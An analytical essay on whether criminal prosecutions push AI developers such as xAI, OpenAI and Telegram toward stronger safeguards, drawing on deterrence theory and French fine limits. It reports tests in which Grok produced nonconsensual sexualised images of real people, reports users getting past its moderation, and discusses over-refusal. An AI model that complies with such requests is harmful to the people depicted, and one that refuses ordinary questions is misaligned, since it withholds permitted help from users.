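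Telegram did take some preventive steps. By its own count, it removed more than 15 million groups and channels in 2024, with removals increasing after the arrest. In December 2024, after years of refusing, it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that supplies lists of known abuse images. Telegram can use those lists to block copies of known images, but they won't match newly generated ones. To prevent new images, an AI developer has to change what its model will make, and Telegram's case provides little evidence about whether prosecutors can make a developer do that.

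### Grok's restrictions came before the search

X introduced its two best-known restrictions on Grok's images before gendarmes searched its Paris office on 3 February 2026. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it began letting only paying users generate images through Grok's account. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reports that this applied to paying users too. X also promised to block people from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*.

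The Paris prosecutors took up the images on 2 January, so they may have contributed to both decisions, but other authorities were also putting pressure on X. On the same day, India's technology ministry ordered X to act. On 8 January the European Commission told X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to AI Forensics. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, Ofcom opened its investigation, and California announced one on the day of the second restriction. The blocks were probably the most urgent problem because xAI lost users immediately. Nobody outside the company can say how much the prosecutors added to the pressure in those twelve days. The February search came three weeks after X announced the restrictions, so it cannot explain them.

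Several groups tested Grok around this time. Nine Reuters reporters submitted photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, as The Independent describes in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The other tests in the table examined images that Grok's account had posted publicly on X.

| Test | Dates | Sample | Result |
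|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 public images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Size not stated | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| Reuters, first round | 14 to 16 January | 55 requests | 45 produced sexualised images (82%) |
| Reuters, second round | 27 to 28 January | 43 requests | 29 produced sexualised images (67%) |
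| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 public conversations with a generated image | About 3% sexualised a real person, mostly without apparent consent |

The fall from about half to under 10 per cent is the largest measured improvement. It happened before X announced its second restriction, so X may have switched on new filters before announcing them. The paywall may also have changed who was requesting images. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards.

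The Reuters results were much worse. In 31 of the 45 requests that Grok fulfilled in the first round, the reporters had warned it that the person in the photo was particularly vulnerable. Grok complied at a lower rate in the second round, but with so few requests, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so before the search, xAI's competitors already had safeguards that worked on these requests.

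Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok's public account on X now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Fontana and colleagues collected the only large sample from after the search. Their 3 per cent cannot be compared with the earlier "under 10 per cent", because they counted only cases in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made one. They say they cannot tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, peaked slightly above 6 per cent, and did not fade away during the five weeks.

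In their breakdown of the requests, only 5 per cent of the confirmed cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, although X had used bikinis as the example in its announcement. More than half involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny costume. This suggests that X had blocked the best-known request and that users had moved on to others, but without a count from December, that is only a plausible guess. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so X could have prevented a noticeable share of them by suspending a few accounts.

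Later, less systematic evidence supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and an American congresswoman. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the material disappeared after Wired asked about it, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. By then French investigating judges had been in charge of the Paris case for a month.

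Since then, people have continued to ask courts for the safeguards that X had promised. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Virginia's investigators said that Grok was still helping them get past its filters shortly before the state sued in November. The suits by Virginia and Oregon also allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

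Prosecutors therefore deserve at most part of the credit for the January restrictions, and no measured improvement followed the search. A small effect can't be ruled out, because nobody is known to have run the same test shortly before and after the search. Reuters could easily have done so by repeating its requests in late February.

### xAI sues a user

In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

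xAI says the man opened several accounts under false names and worded his requests to deceive Grok's moderation, according to Clubic. The company wants damages and an order barring him from Grok. Its complaint accuses him of "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends" and of exposing xAI to legal risk.

It is reasonable for xAI to sue the user if the allegations against him are true. But Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) notes that xAI was also being sued over images Grok had made, and that Musk had promoted the undressing trend. The user was already facing criminal charges, so the suit probably matters more for xAI's defence in other courts than for deterring him.

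In its complaint, xAI said that so far in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests (Brittain, 2026, *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*). The number of arrests may not be low, because one person can be the subject of many reports and police need time to act. But if Virginia and Oregon are right, most of the reports were too incomplete to use. The figures also do not cover 2025, so they cannot show whether xAI became stricter after the Paris search.

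Like Telegram's disclosures, these figures are about catching users. To judge Grok's safeguards, one would need to know how often people asked for illegal images and how often Grok provided them.

### OpenAI and the police

OpenAI announced its main changes before Florida began investigating it.

| Date | Pressure | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sue | Staff review conversations about harming others and may report an imminent threat to the police |
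| 29 September 2025 | The Raine suit; a federal consumer-protection inquiry into chatbots and children | Parental controls for ChatGPT |
| 26 February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February; demands from Canadian ministers | Looser criteria for reporting users, a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return |
| 21 April 2026 | Florida's criminal investigation | Denial of responsibility; continued cooperation with investigators |

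The most specific change followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had earlier banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account but had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. After the shooting, it wrote to the Canadian government that a user would no longer have to reveal a target, a method and a time before staff could report them. It acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

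The change came 16 days after the shooting and less than a week after the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI employees had discussed calling the police. Florida's criminal investigation began eight weeks later, so the pressure came from a public scandal and a government that could legislate. Private lawsuits are the most likely cause of the parental controls, although OpenAI may already have been working on them.

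*Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating with Florida's prosecutors. Their investigation may have had an effect that is not yet visible, because a company that must hand over its rules has a reason to check whether its staff follow them. But the prosecutors who wrote to ten AI companies on 3 December still complained that OpenAI's usage policies refer only vaguely to weapons and do not specifically mention firearms, according to *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 2026).

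Their other criticism is that OpenAI has no rule requiring it to alert the police. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise to Canada, which made it easier for staff to report someone but did not require them to. There are good reasons to leave staff some discretion, since many people write violent fiction or say alarming things they do not mean, and a visit from armed police can endanger them.

Police referral can prevent harm that Telegram's disclosures usually cannot, because the company may contact the police before anyone has committed a crime. How much it helps depends on the time available. OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the attack. The gunman at Florida State University fired his first shot only two and a half hours after asking about media coverage. In that time, software would have had to flag the conversation, an employee read it, and police in Tallahassee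 find him. Refusing to explain the shotgun's safety catch would have been quicker, though he could have looked it up elsewhere.

Very few tests have measured whether ChatGPT's answers to violent users have improved. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model met its standards in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI set and graded that test itself, and the improvement came six months before Florida's investigation. At the end of 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as teenage boys planning attacks and found that eight of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, usually helped them. No later round of that test appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the February 2026 changes or the Florida investigation changed what ChatGPT tells such users.

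### Other companies, and what investors hear

Character.AI changed its product more than xAI or OpenAI did. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the service's main attraction. Bereaved parents, including Megan Garcia, had brought civil suits against the company, but it was not publicly known to be under criminal investigation. Civil claims can therefore be enough to make a company withdraw a feature, at least when the company is small and the claims are about children's deaths.

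No large AI developer is known to have left a country because of a criminal case. X's promise to block some images in places where they are illegal comes closest to a withdrawal. Because the promise depends on local law, it may be due more to the legislators who banned the images than to the prosecutors who opened cases.

xAI has also resisted such laws. Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000. xAI sued the state in July, citing free speech (Rochefort (2026), in *xAI attaque en justice l'État*). Reports differ on what happened next. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reported in September that the company had lost. In October gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that it had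 stopped enforcement. Both could be right if xAI lost an early request and won a later one, but the October article also says that xAI succeeded before the law took effect, which doesn't fit the September report. A company can oppose nonconsensual images and still think a particular law is too broad. Even so, the suit makes it harder to believe that legal pressure had persuaded xAI to accept outside control of Grok.

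In China, arrests ended Alien Chat and presumably the pornographic chatbot in Yuyao. Small companies like these depend on a few people whom the police can reach, so arrests can shut them down, whereas searching X's Paris office could not shut down X.

What happened to other Chinese companion apps is less clear. In June 2025, three months before the Alien Chat convictions, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app backed by a much larger company, over conversations harmful to minors. The operator promised to fix the problem. New national standards on filters and refusals followed in November. An app that tightened its prompts that winter may have been responding to the regulator, the standards or the prison sentences, and there is no public count of how many apps made changes for each reason.

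Securities filings can also show whether companies take criminal cases seriously. According to InternetUA, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May 2026, before its stock market listing, that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal complaints, some of them about Grok. Clubic puts the sum at more than 460 million euros and attributes all of it to Grok. The two amounts are about the same, so Clubic probably overstated Grok's share.

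The Paris case can explain very little of that money. French courts can fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual. For the platform offence, which carries the highest fine of the nine, that is about five million euros. Three companies fined at that level would owe about 15 million euros. Civil damages and regulators' fines can be far larger. The criminal case threatens Musk and Yaccarino personally, but that risk is not recorded as an amount in the company's accounts.

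American rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important legal proceedings, including those they know a government is considering. These rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both filed for listings in 2026. Such a disclosure is weak evidence of a safer product, because a company can make it without changing its filters, and lawyers list every serious threat they can think of to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

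## How the threat of prosecution affects spending on safety

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a company pays for a safeguard that costs less than the expected sanction it avoids. The expected sanction is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose an image filter costs €1 million and cuts the chance of a conviction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. With a €5 million fine, the filter saves an expected €300,000, so a company that cares only about money will not buy it. With a €120 million fine, the filter saves an expected €7.2 million, so the company will buy it.

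A safeguard can also drive away customers. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies behind Grok deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product, and that they saw a market opportunity in sexualised images of real people. If so, adding a filter would have lost xAI some of those users as well as taking up its engineers' time, and only a sanction that outweighed both would have changed the decision.

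*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) sets the sanction at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that a company faces the full cost of the harm it causes. If an offence does €10 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four such offences, the sanction should be €40 million. French courts cannot follow this formula because the law caps their fines.

### French fines and the EU's fine on X

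French companies can be fined up to five times the maximum for individuals. The Cour de cassation (2018) held that this is a general rule when it upheld two fines of €5,000 each against a construction company. The table applies the rule to the main offences in the Paris case that a company can commit.

| Offence | Maximum fine for an individual | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing sexual deepfakes online | €75,000 | €375,000 |
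| Recording or transmitting CSAM, basic offence | €75,000 | €375,000 |
| CSAM offences as an organised group | €500,000 | €2.5 million |
| Enabling illegal transactions on a platform | €500,000 | €2.5 million |
| The same platform offence as an organised group | €1 million | €5 million |

The figure for the basic CSAM fine comes from the 2013 version of the Code pénal's *Article 227-23*, and the figures for platform fines come from Mullenex. For sexual deepfakes, prosecutors first cited a fine of €60,000, according to itmania.hu, but online publication raises it to €75,000. The number of images makes little difference to these limits, because a French court that convicts a defendant of several such offences in one trial can impose only one fine, up to the highest maximum among them.

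In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, 24 times the highest amount in the table. AP's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) describes it as the first decision of its kind under the Digital Services Act, after a two-year investigation. The fine concerned X's misleading blue ticks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data, not Grok. The Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The fine was still smaller than expected, and the Commission did not take the revenues of Musk's other businesses into account, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

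French courts have usually imposed far less than the maximum. The Ministère de la Justice (2008) put the average fine on convicted companies in the early 2000s at €10,916. In a second publication, the Ministère de la Justice (2008) counted 2,340 convicted companies between 2002 and 2005, and found that courts had acquitted 26 per cent of the companies prosecuted, six times the rate for individuals. These figures are two decades old and cover companies of every size, so they are weak evidence of what a court would do to X. Still, a finance director who considered only fines would worry much more about EU regulators in Brussels than about the judges in Paris.

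### What the fines leave out

Managers have other reasons to worry about a prosecution. Several of the alleged offences in Paris carry up to ten years in prison, and a company cannot serve a sentence for its chief executive. Arlen and Kraakman point out that individuals often lack the money to pay a fine as large as the harm they caused. Musk, by contrast, could easily pay any French fine, so the only French penalties likely to matter to him personally are prison and a warrant that keeps him out of the EU.

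A search is costly even if no charge follows, partly because whatever prosecutors find may later help regulators or people suing the company.

Reputation is harder to assess. Arlen and Kraakman cite research showing that companies lose business after some kinds of crime, such as fraud. Customers have a reason to leave a company that cheated them, but with a sexual deepfake, the customer is the person who asked for the picture and the victim is often a stranger. Some users may take a scandal as a sign that the product will do what they want. Advertisers, business customers and future employees are more likely to punish the company, so a developer that depends on them has more to lose than one that sells subscriptions to people who want fewer restrictions.

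The threat of prosecution falls on managers more than on shareholders. A manager who is afraid of prison may spend more of the company's money on safety than is financially justified. That manager also has a reason to avoid learning about problems.

### How monitoring can increase liability

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, described how criminal liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and developed the argument with Reinier Kraakman three years later. Monitoring reduces a company's expected liability by discouraging some wrongdoing, but also increases it by creating evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs. If the second effect is larger, a company that wants to minimise its liability will not monitor its staff.

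Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter fraud, but prosecutors can subpoena them. In a real case, the government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's documents and taped calls as evidence against it.

The following example uses invented numbers for an AI company that is deciding whether to monitor for a particular offence.

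| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offence | 10% | 6% |
| Chance that the authorities detect an offence | 20% | 50% |
| Expected liability as a share of the sanction | 2% | 3% |
| Expected liability if the sanction is €100 million | €2 million | €3 million |
| Chance of an offence that nobody punishes | 8% | 3% |

Everyone else is better off if the company monitors, because there are fewer offences and the authorities catch more of the remaining ones. But the company is €1 million worse off, even before paying for the monitoring. A higher sanction increases this loss. If the sanction were €1 billion, monitoring would add €10 million to the company's expected liability.

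The result reverses if a company that monitors gets a reduction of more than one third, since two thirds of 3 per cent is 2 per cent. With a reduction of one half, its expected liability falls to €1.5 million, which is €500,000 less than without monitoring, so the company will monitor if doing so costs less than that. If monitoring costs €200,000, the company will monitor only if the reduction exceeds 40 per cent.

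Arlen's argument depends on the authorities being unlikely to detect the offence by themselves. Grok posted its images publicly on X, where researchers and journalists could count them. If the authorities would detect 90 per cent of such offences without monitoring and 95 per cent with it, monitoring would reduce X's expected liability from 9 per cent of the sanction to 5.7 per cent, so X would have a good reason to monitor. The problem is more serious for private conversations, which outsiders rarely see.

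It also matters less for filters. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing, which makes detection more likely, from prevention, which makes the offence harder to commit. Reviewing conversations afterwards is policing, whereas a filter that blocks an illegal request is mainly prevention. An ordinary threat of liability gives a company a reason to install such a filter.

### Chat logs, red teams and police reports

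Arlen and Kraakman mostly assume that a company is liable for its employees' offences whether or not it tried to prevent them. In the AI cases, prosecutors usually have to prove what someone at the company knew or intended. Monitoring can therefore give someone at the company the knowledge that prosecutors need to prove, as well as produce evidence of the crime.

**Chat-log review.** An employee who reads a conversation about a planned shooting may be able to prevent the shooting. If the employee does nothing, the review mainly produces evidence against the company. Software that flags dangerous conversations has the same effect if nobody reads the flags.

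Internal red-teamers try to make their own company's model misbehave before outsiders do. They might find that it helps with violent plans in 30 of 100 attempts. Engineers need that number to judge whether a new filter works, but a prosecutor could use it to argue that managers released the model knowing the danger. A company worried about this might test only easy cases, keep the results out of writing, or give them to lawyers first, any of which would make the model harder to fix.

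Incident records create a similar conflict. Virginia and Oregon, for example, cite xAI's CSAM reports in their suits. American law requires online services to report CSAM they know about but not to search for it, so a company that searches thoroughly will file more reports than one that does not search. Prosecutors would discourage searching if they treated a large number of reports as proof of guilt. The states' complaint that xAI's reports were too incomplete to use does not discourage searching, because xAI could answer it by filing more complete reports.

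In the Tumbler Ridge case, the most damaging evidence about OpenAI is its employees' discussion of whether to report the shooter to the police. That discussion would not have happened if the company had never reviewed the shooter's activity. This does not excuse a bad decision, but it gives other companies a reason to hesitate before creating a review team.

Fear of prosecution could plausibly lead AI developers to test less, though no large developer is publicly known to have done so for this reason. A company that avoids testing to stay ignorant of risks could still be liable under the rules on wilful blindness or negligence. A company that destroys records to frustrate an investigation risks a separate charge of obstruction.

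### Giving companies a reason to monitor

Arlen and Kraakman's main remedy is a large sanction, substantially reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company would still pay something for offences that occurred despite its monitoring, so it would have a reason to prevent offences as well as look for them.

American sentencing rules have included such credit since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the credit is too small. The percentage reduction is lowest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime and for those with earlier offences. Crimes by managers of large companies are also the hardest for outsiders to detect. Arlen cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the rules took effect as before, which suggests that companies were not detecting and reporting them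 sooner.

Prosecutors can offer companies more leniency than judges can. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but drop it later if the company meets agreed conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Under either, the company usually pays a penalty and may have to improve its internal controls. In 1999, the Justice Department encouraged prosecutors to consider a company's compliance efforts and cooperation before charging it. In May 2025, the department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Those might well include CSAM or the involvement of senior managers in the offense.

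An agreement with prosecutors could require an AI developer to accept independent testing and fix, by a deadline, whatever the testers find. But prosecutors would be writing technical rules for one company, usually without a regulator's expertise, and the US Justice Department has already accused French prosecutors of regulating through prosecution. French prosecutors also have less to offer. French Business Law's *Article 41-3-1 A* describes a settlement for companies that admit criminal liability, with a fine of up to five times the maximum for an individual. This settlement is available only for less serious offences and before a case reaches the judges. It might have suited a narrow case about sexual deepfakes, but it does not guarantee a lower fine for monitoring.

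A compliance defence would go further and acquit a company that had taken reasonable precautions. British law already allows this defence for companies charged with failing to prevent bribery. For a developer, it would remove most of the danger in keeping records, since good records would help to prove the defence. But a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable testing for a new kind of model, and a company that met the standard would pay nothing for the harm its product still caused. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that Arlen opposes such a defence and favours deferred and non-prosecution agreements, along with prosecuting the responsible officers.

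Scholars disagree about how much credit companies need. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a firm, as happened to the accountants Arthur Andersen, may discourage professional firms from monitoring. *Crime and the Corporation* is more sceptical and asks whether large companies treat the likely penalty as a cost of doing business. The small French fines support that suspicion for a company of X's size. A reduction in a €5 million fine would hardly affect its budget, so a French prosecutor would have to offer something managers value more, such as an end to their personal risk. The law on personal liability gives prosecutors little room to promise that for serious offences.

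#### Protection for safety tests

Some American states have protected companies' environmental audits from use as evidence, and a similar privilege could cover red-team reports. Arlen and Kraakman found that the environmental privilege did not give companies adequate reason to monitor, investigate and report. A broad privilege for AI tests would also keep the best proof of recklessness out of court: a report that managers read and ignored. Legislators could instead protect a report only if the company acted on its findings within a reasonable time. That would make testing less risky without protecting managers who release a model they know to be dangerous.

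Testing whether a model can produce CSAM poses a special problem because the test itself may create an illegal image. US federal law does not appear to have a general exception for developers. It offers a defence to people who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a tester who deliberately generates hundreds would not qualify. Britain's system of ministerial permits for testing is more practical.

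A developer does not need permission to run illegal requests through its filter if it keeps the model from producing an image. It can also check whether the model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that can do both can probably combine them. Neither test shows how often an illegal image would reach a user. A narrow exception for authorised testers, with secure storage and prompt deletion, would let developers measure that directly. The exception should not cover anyone who merely claims to be doing research, because offenders could make the same claim.

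### What research on corporate crime has found

In other industries, punishment has had disappointing results as a deterrent. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy, such as inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combining approaches reduced offending more consistently, among both companies and individuals.

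The table shows the averages for companies from *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). These averages come from studies that compared companies at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

| Approach | Type of measure | Effect sizes combined | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | Marginal |
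| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Punishment | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Mixed approaches | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

A difference of 0.87 standard deviations is large, but it is hard to trust because 18 correlations for the same kind of policy average slightly below zero. The correlation for mixed approaches is more consistent but small, since 0.11 corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. Punishment was no more effective with individuals than with companies. Eleven correlations for individuals averaged 0.03, which is little evidence that threatening people personally is reliably more effective.

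Only 4 of the review's 25 average effects were statistically significant. Punishment may still deter, because most averages combined fewer than ten effect sizes and could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study designs were often weak, and in the two groups where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments showed less deterrence than other studies did. Authorities may also punish the worst companies most, which can make enforcement look ineffective even if it helps.

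The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues, which is also more cautious about inspections. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose work on combining persuasion with punishment influenced the field, praised the team in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but acknowledged that the available studies had limits for most of its tests. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) later used their own data to show that averaging studies is problematic when researchers define "corporate crime" so differently.

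These findings apply only loosely to AI. The studies covered offences such as price fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces, where a company usually knows the rule and can choose to follow it. An AI developer may be trying to prevent an output that nobody chose, and courts have not settled how the law applies. Inspectors can visit a factory and measure its emissions, but no agency routinely inspects ChatGPT or Grok in the same way. AI also has too few large developers and too few prosecutions for a similar study.

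The research suggests that one spectacular prosecution may not improve an industry's safeguards. It gives somewhat more support to regular outside testing, combined with advice and credible penalties for companies that ignore the results. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element. For image generators, a regulator could submit the same requests every month and publish the refusal rates, which would also show whether an investigation had changed anything.

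### The side effects of more caution

A developer afraid of prosecution may make its chatbot refuse too many questions. The company earns almost nothing from answering a hunter's question about a shotgun, but it could face an investigation if the person asking turns out to be a murderer. Refusing everyone costs the company little, but the hunter, a novelist and a nurse asking about overdoses all lose useful information. Competition limits this, because annoyed users can switch to another chatbot. Companies can also tell dangerous users from others more accurately by looking at the whole conversation, though that requires closer monitoring.

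Surveillance has a similar imbalance. The company may be blamed for failing to report a killer, while the user suffers most of the harm from a mistaken police visit. Even software that wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000 would produce 9,000 false alarms a week among 900 million weekly users. Human reviewers could remove many of them, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations. People who expect this may stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, or move to a service that keeps no records. It would help if companies reported users only when danger seemed imminent and published figures on mistaken reports. Prosecutors who demand more referrals should ask for both.

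Fines are less likely to deter small companies, because a start-up with no money cannot pay a penalty equal to the harm it causes. Prison may be the only threat that matters to its founders. An investigation can also destroy a start-up more easily, since it may be unable to afford lawyers or a review team that OpenAI could easily pay for. Rules that give credit only for an expensive compliance department would favour large companies without necessarily making their models safer, so giving credit for a few well-chosen tests would be fairer.

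Open-weight developers, who let people download and run their models, cannot review conversations on other people's computers. A legal duty to monitor every use would effectively ban the release of such models. These developers can still filter training data, test a model before release and publish its known weaknesses, so any credit for safety work should depend on steps they can take. There is some reason to be strict with them, because they cannot recall a released model. But if responsible developers stop releasing models, users can still download models from developers whom prosecutors cannot reach.

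Fear of prosecution can also move money from engineers to lawyers. Some legal work improves safety, such as deciding who must act on a warning and by when. Other work mainly protects the company, such as rewriting the terms of use or sending test results through lawyers to keep them confidential. In the United States, a company may restrict who sees a damaging report to preserve that confidentiality. The engineers who could fix the model may then learn less about what is wrong with it.
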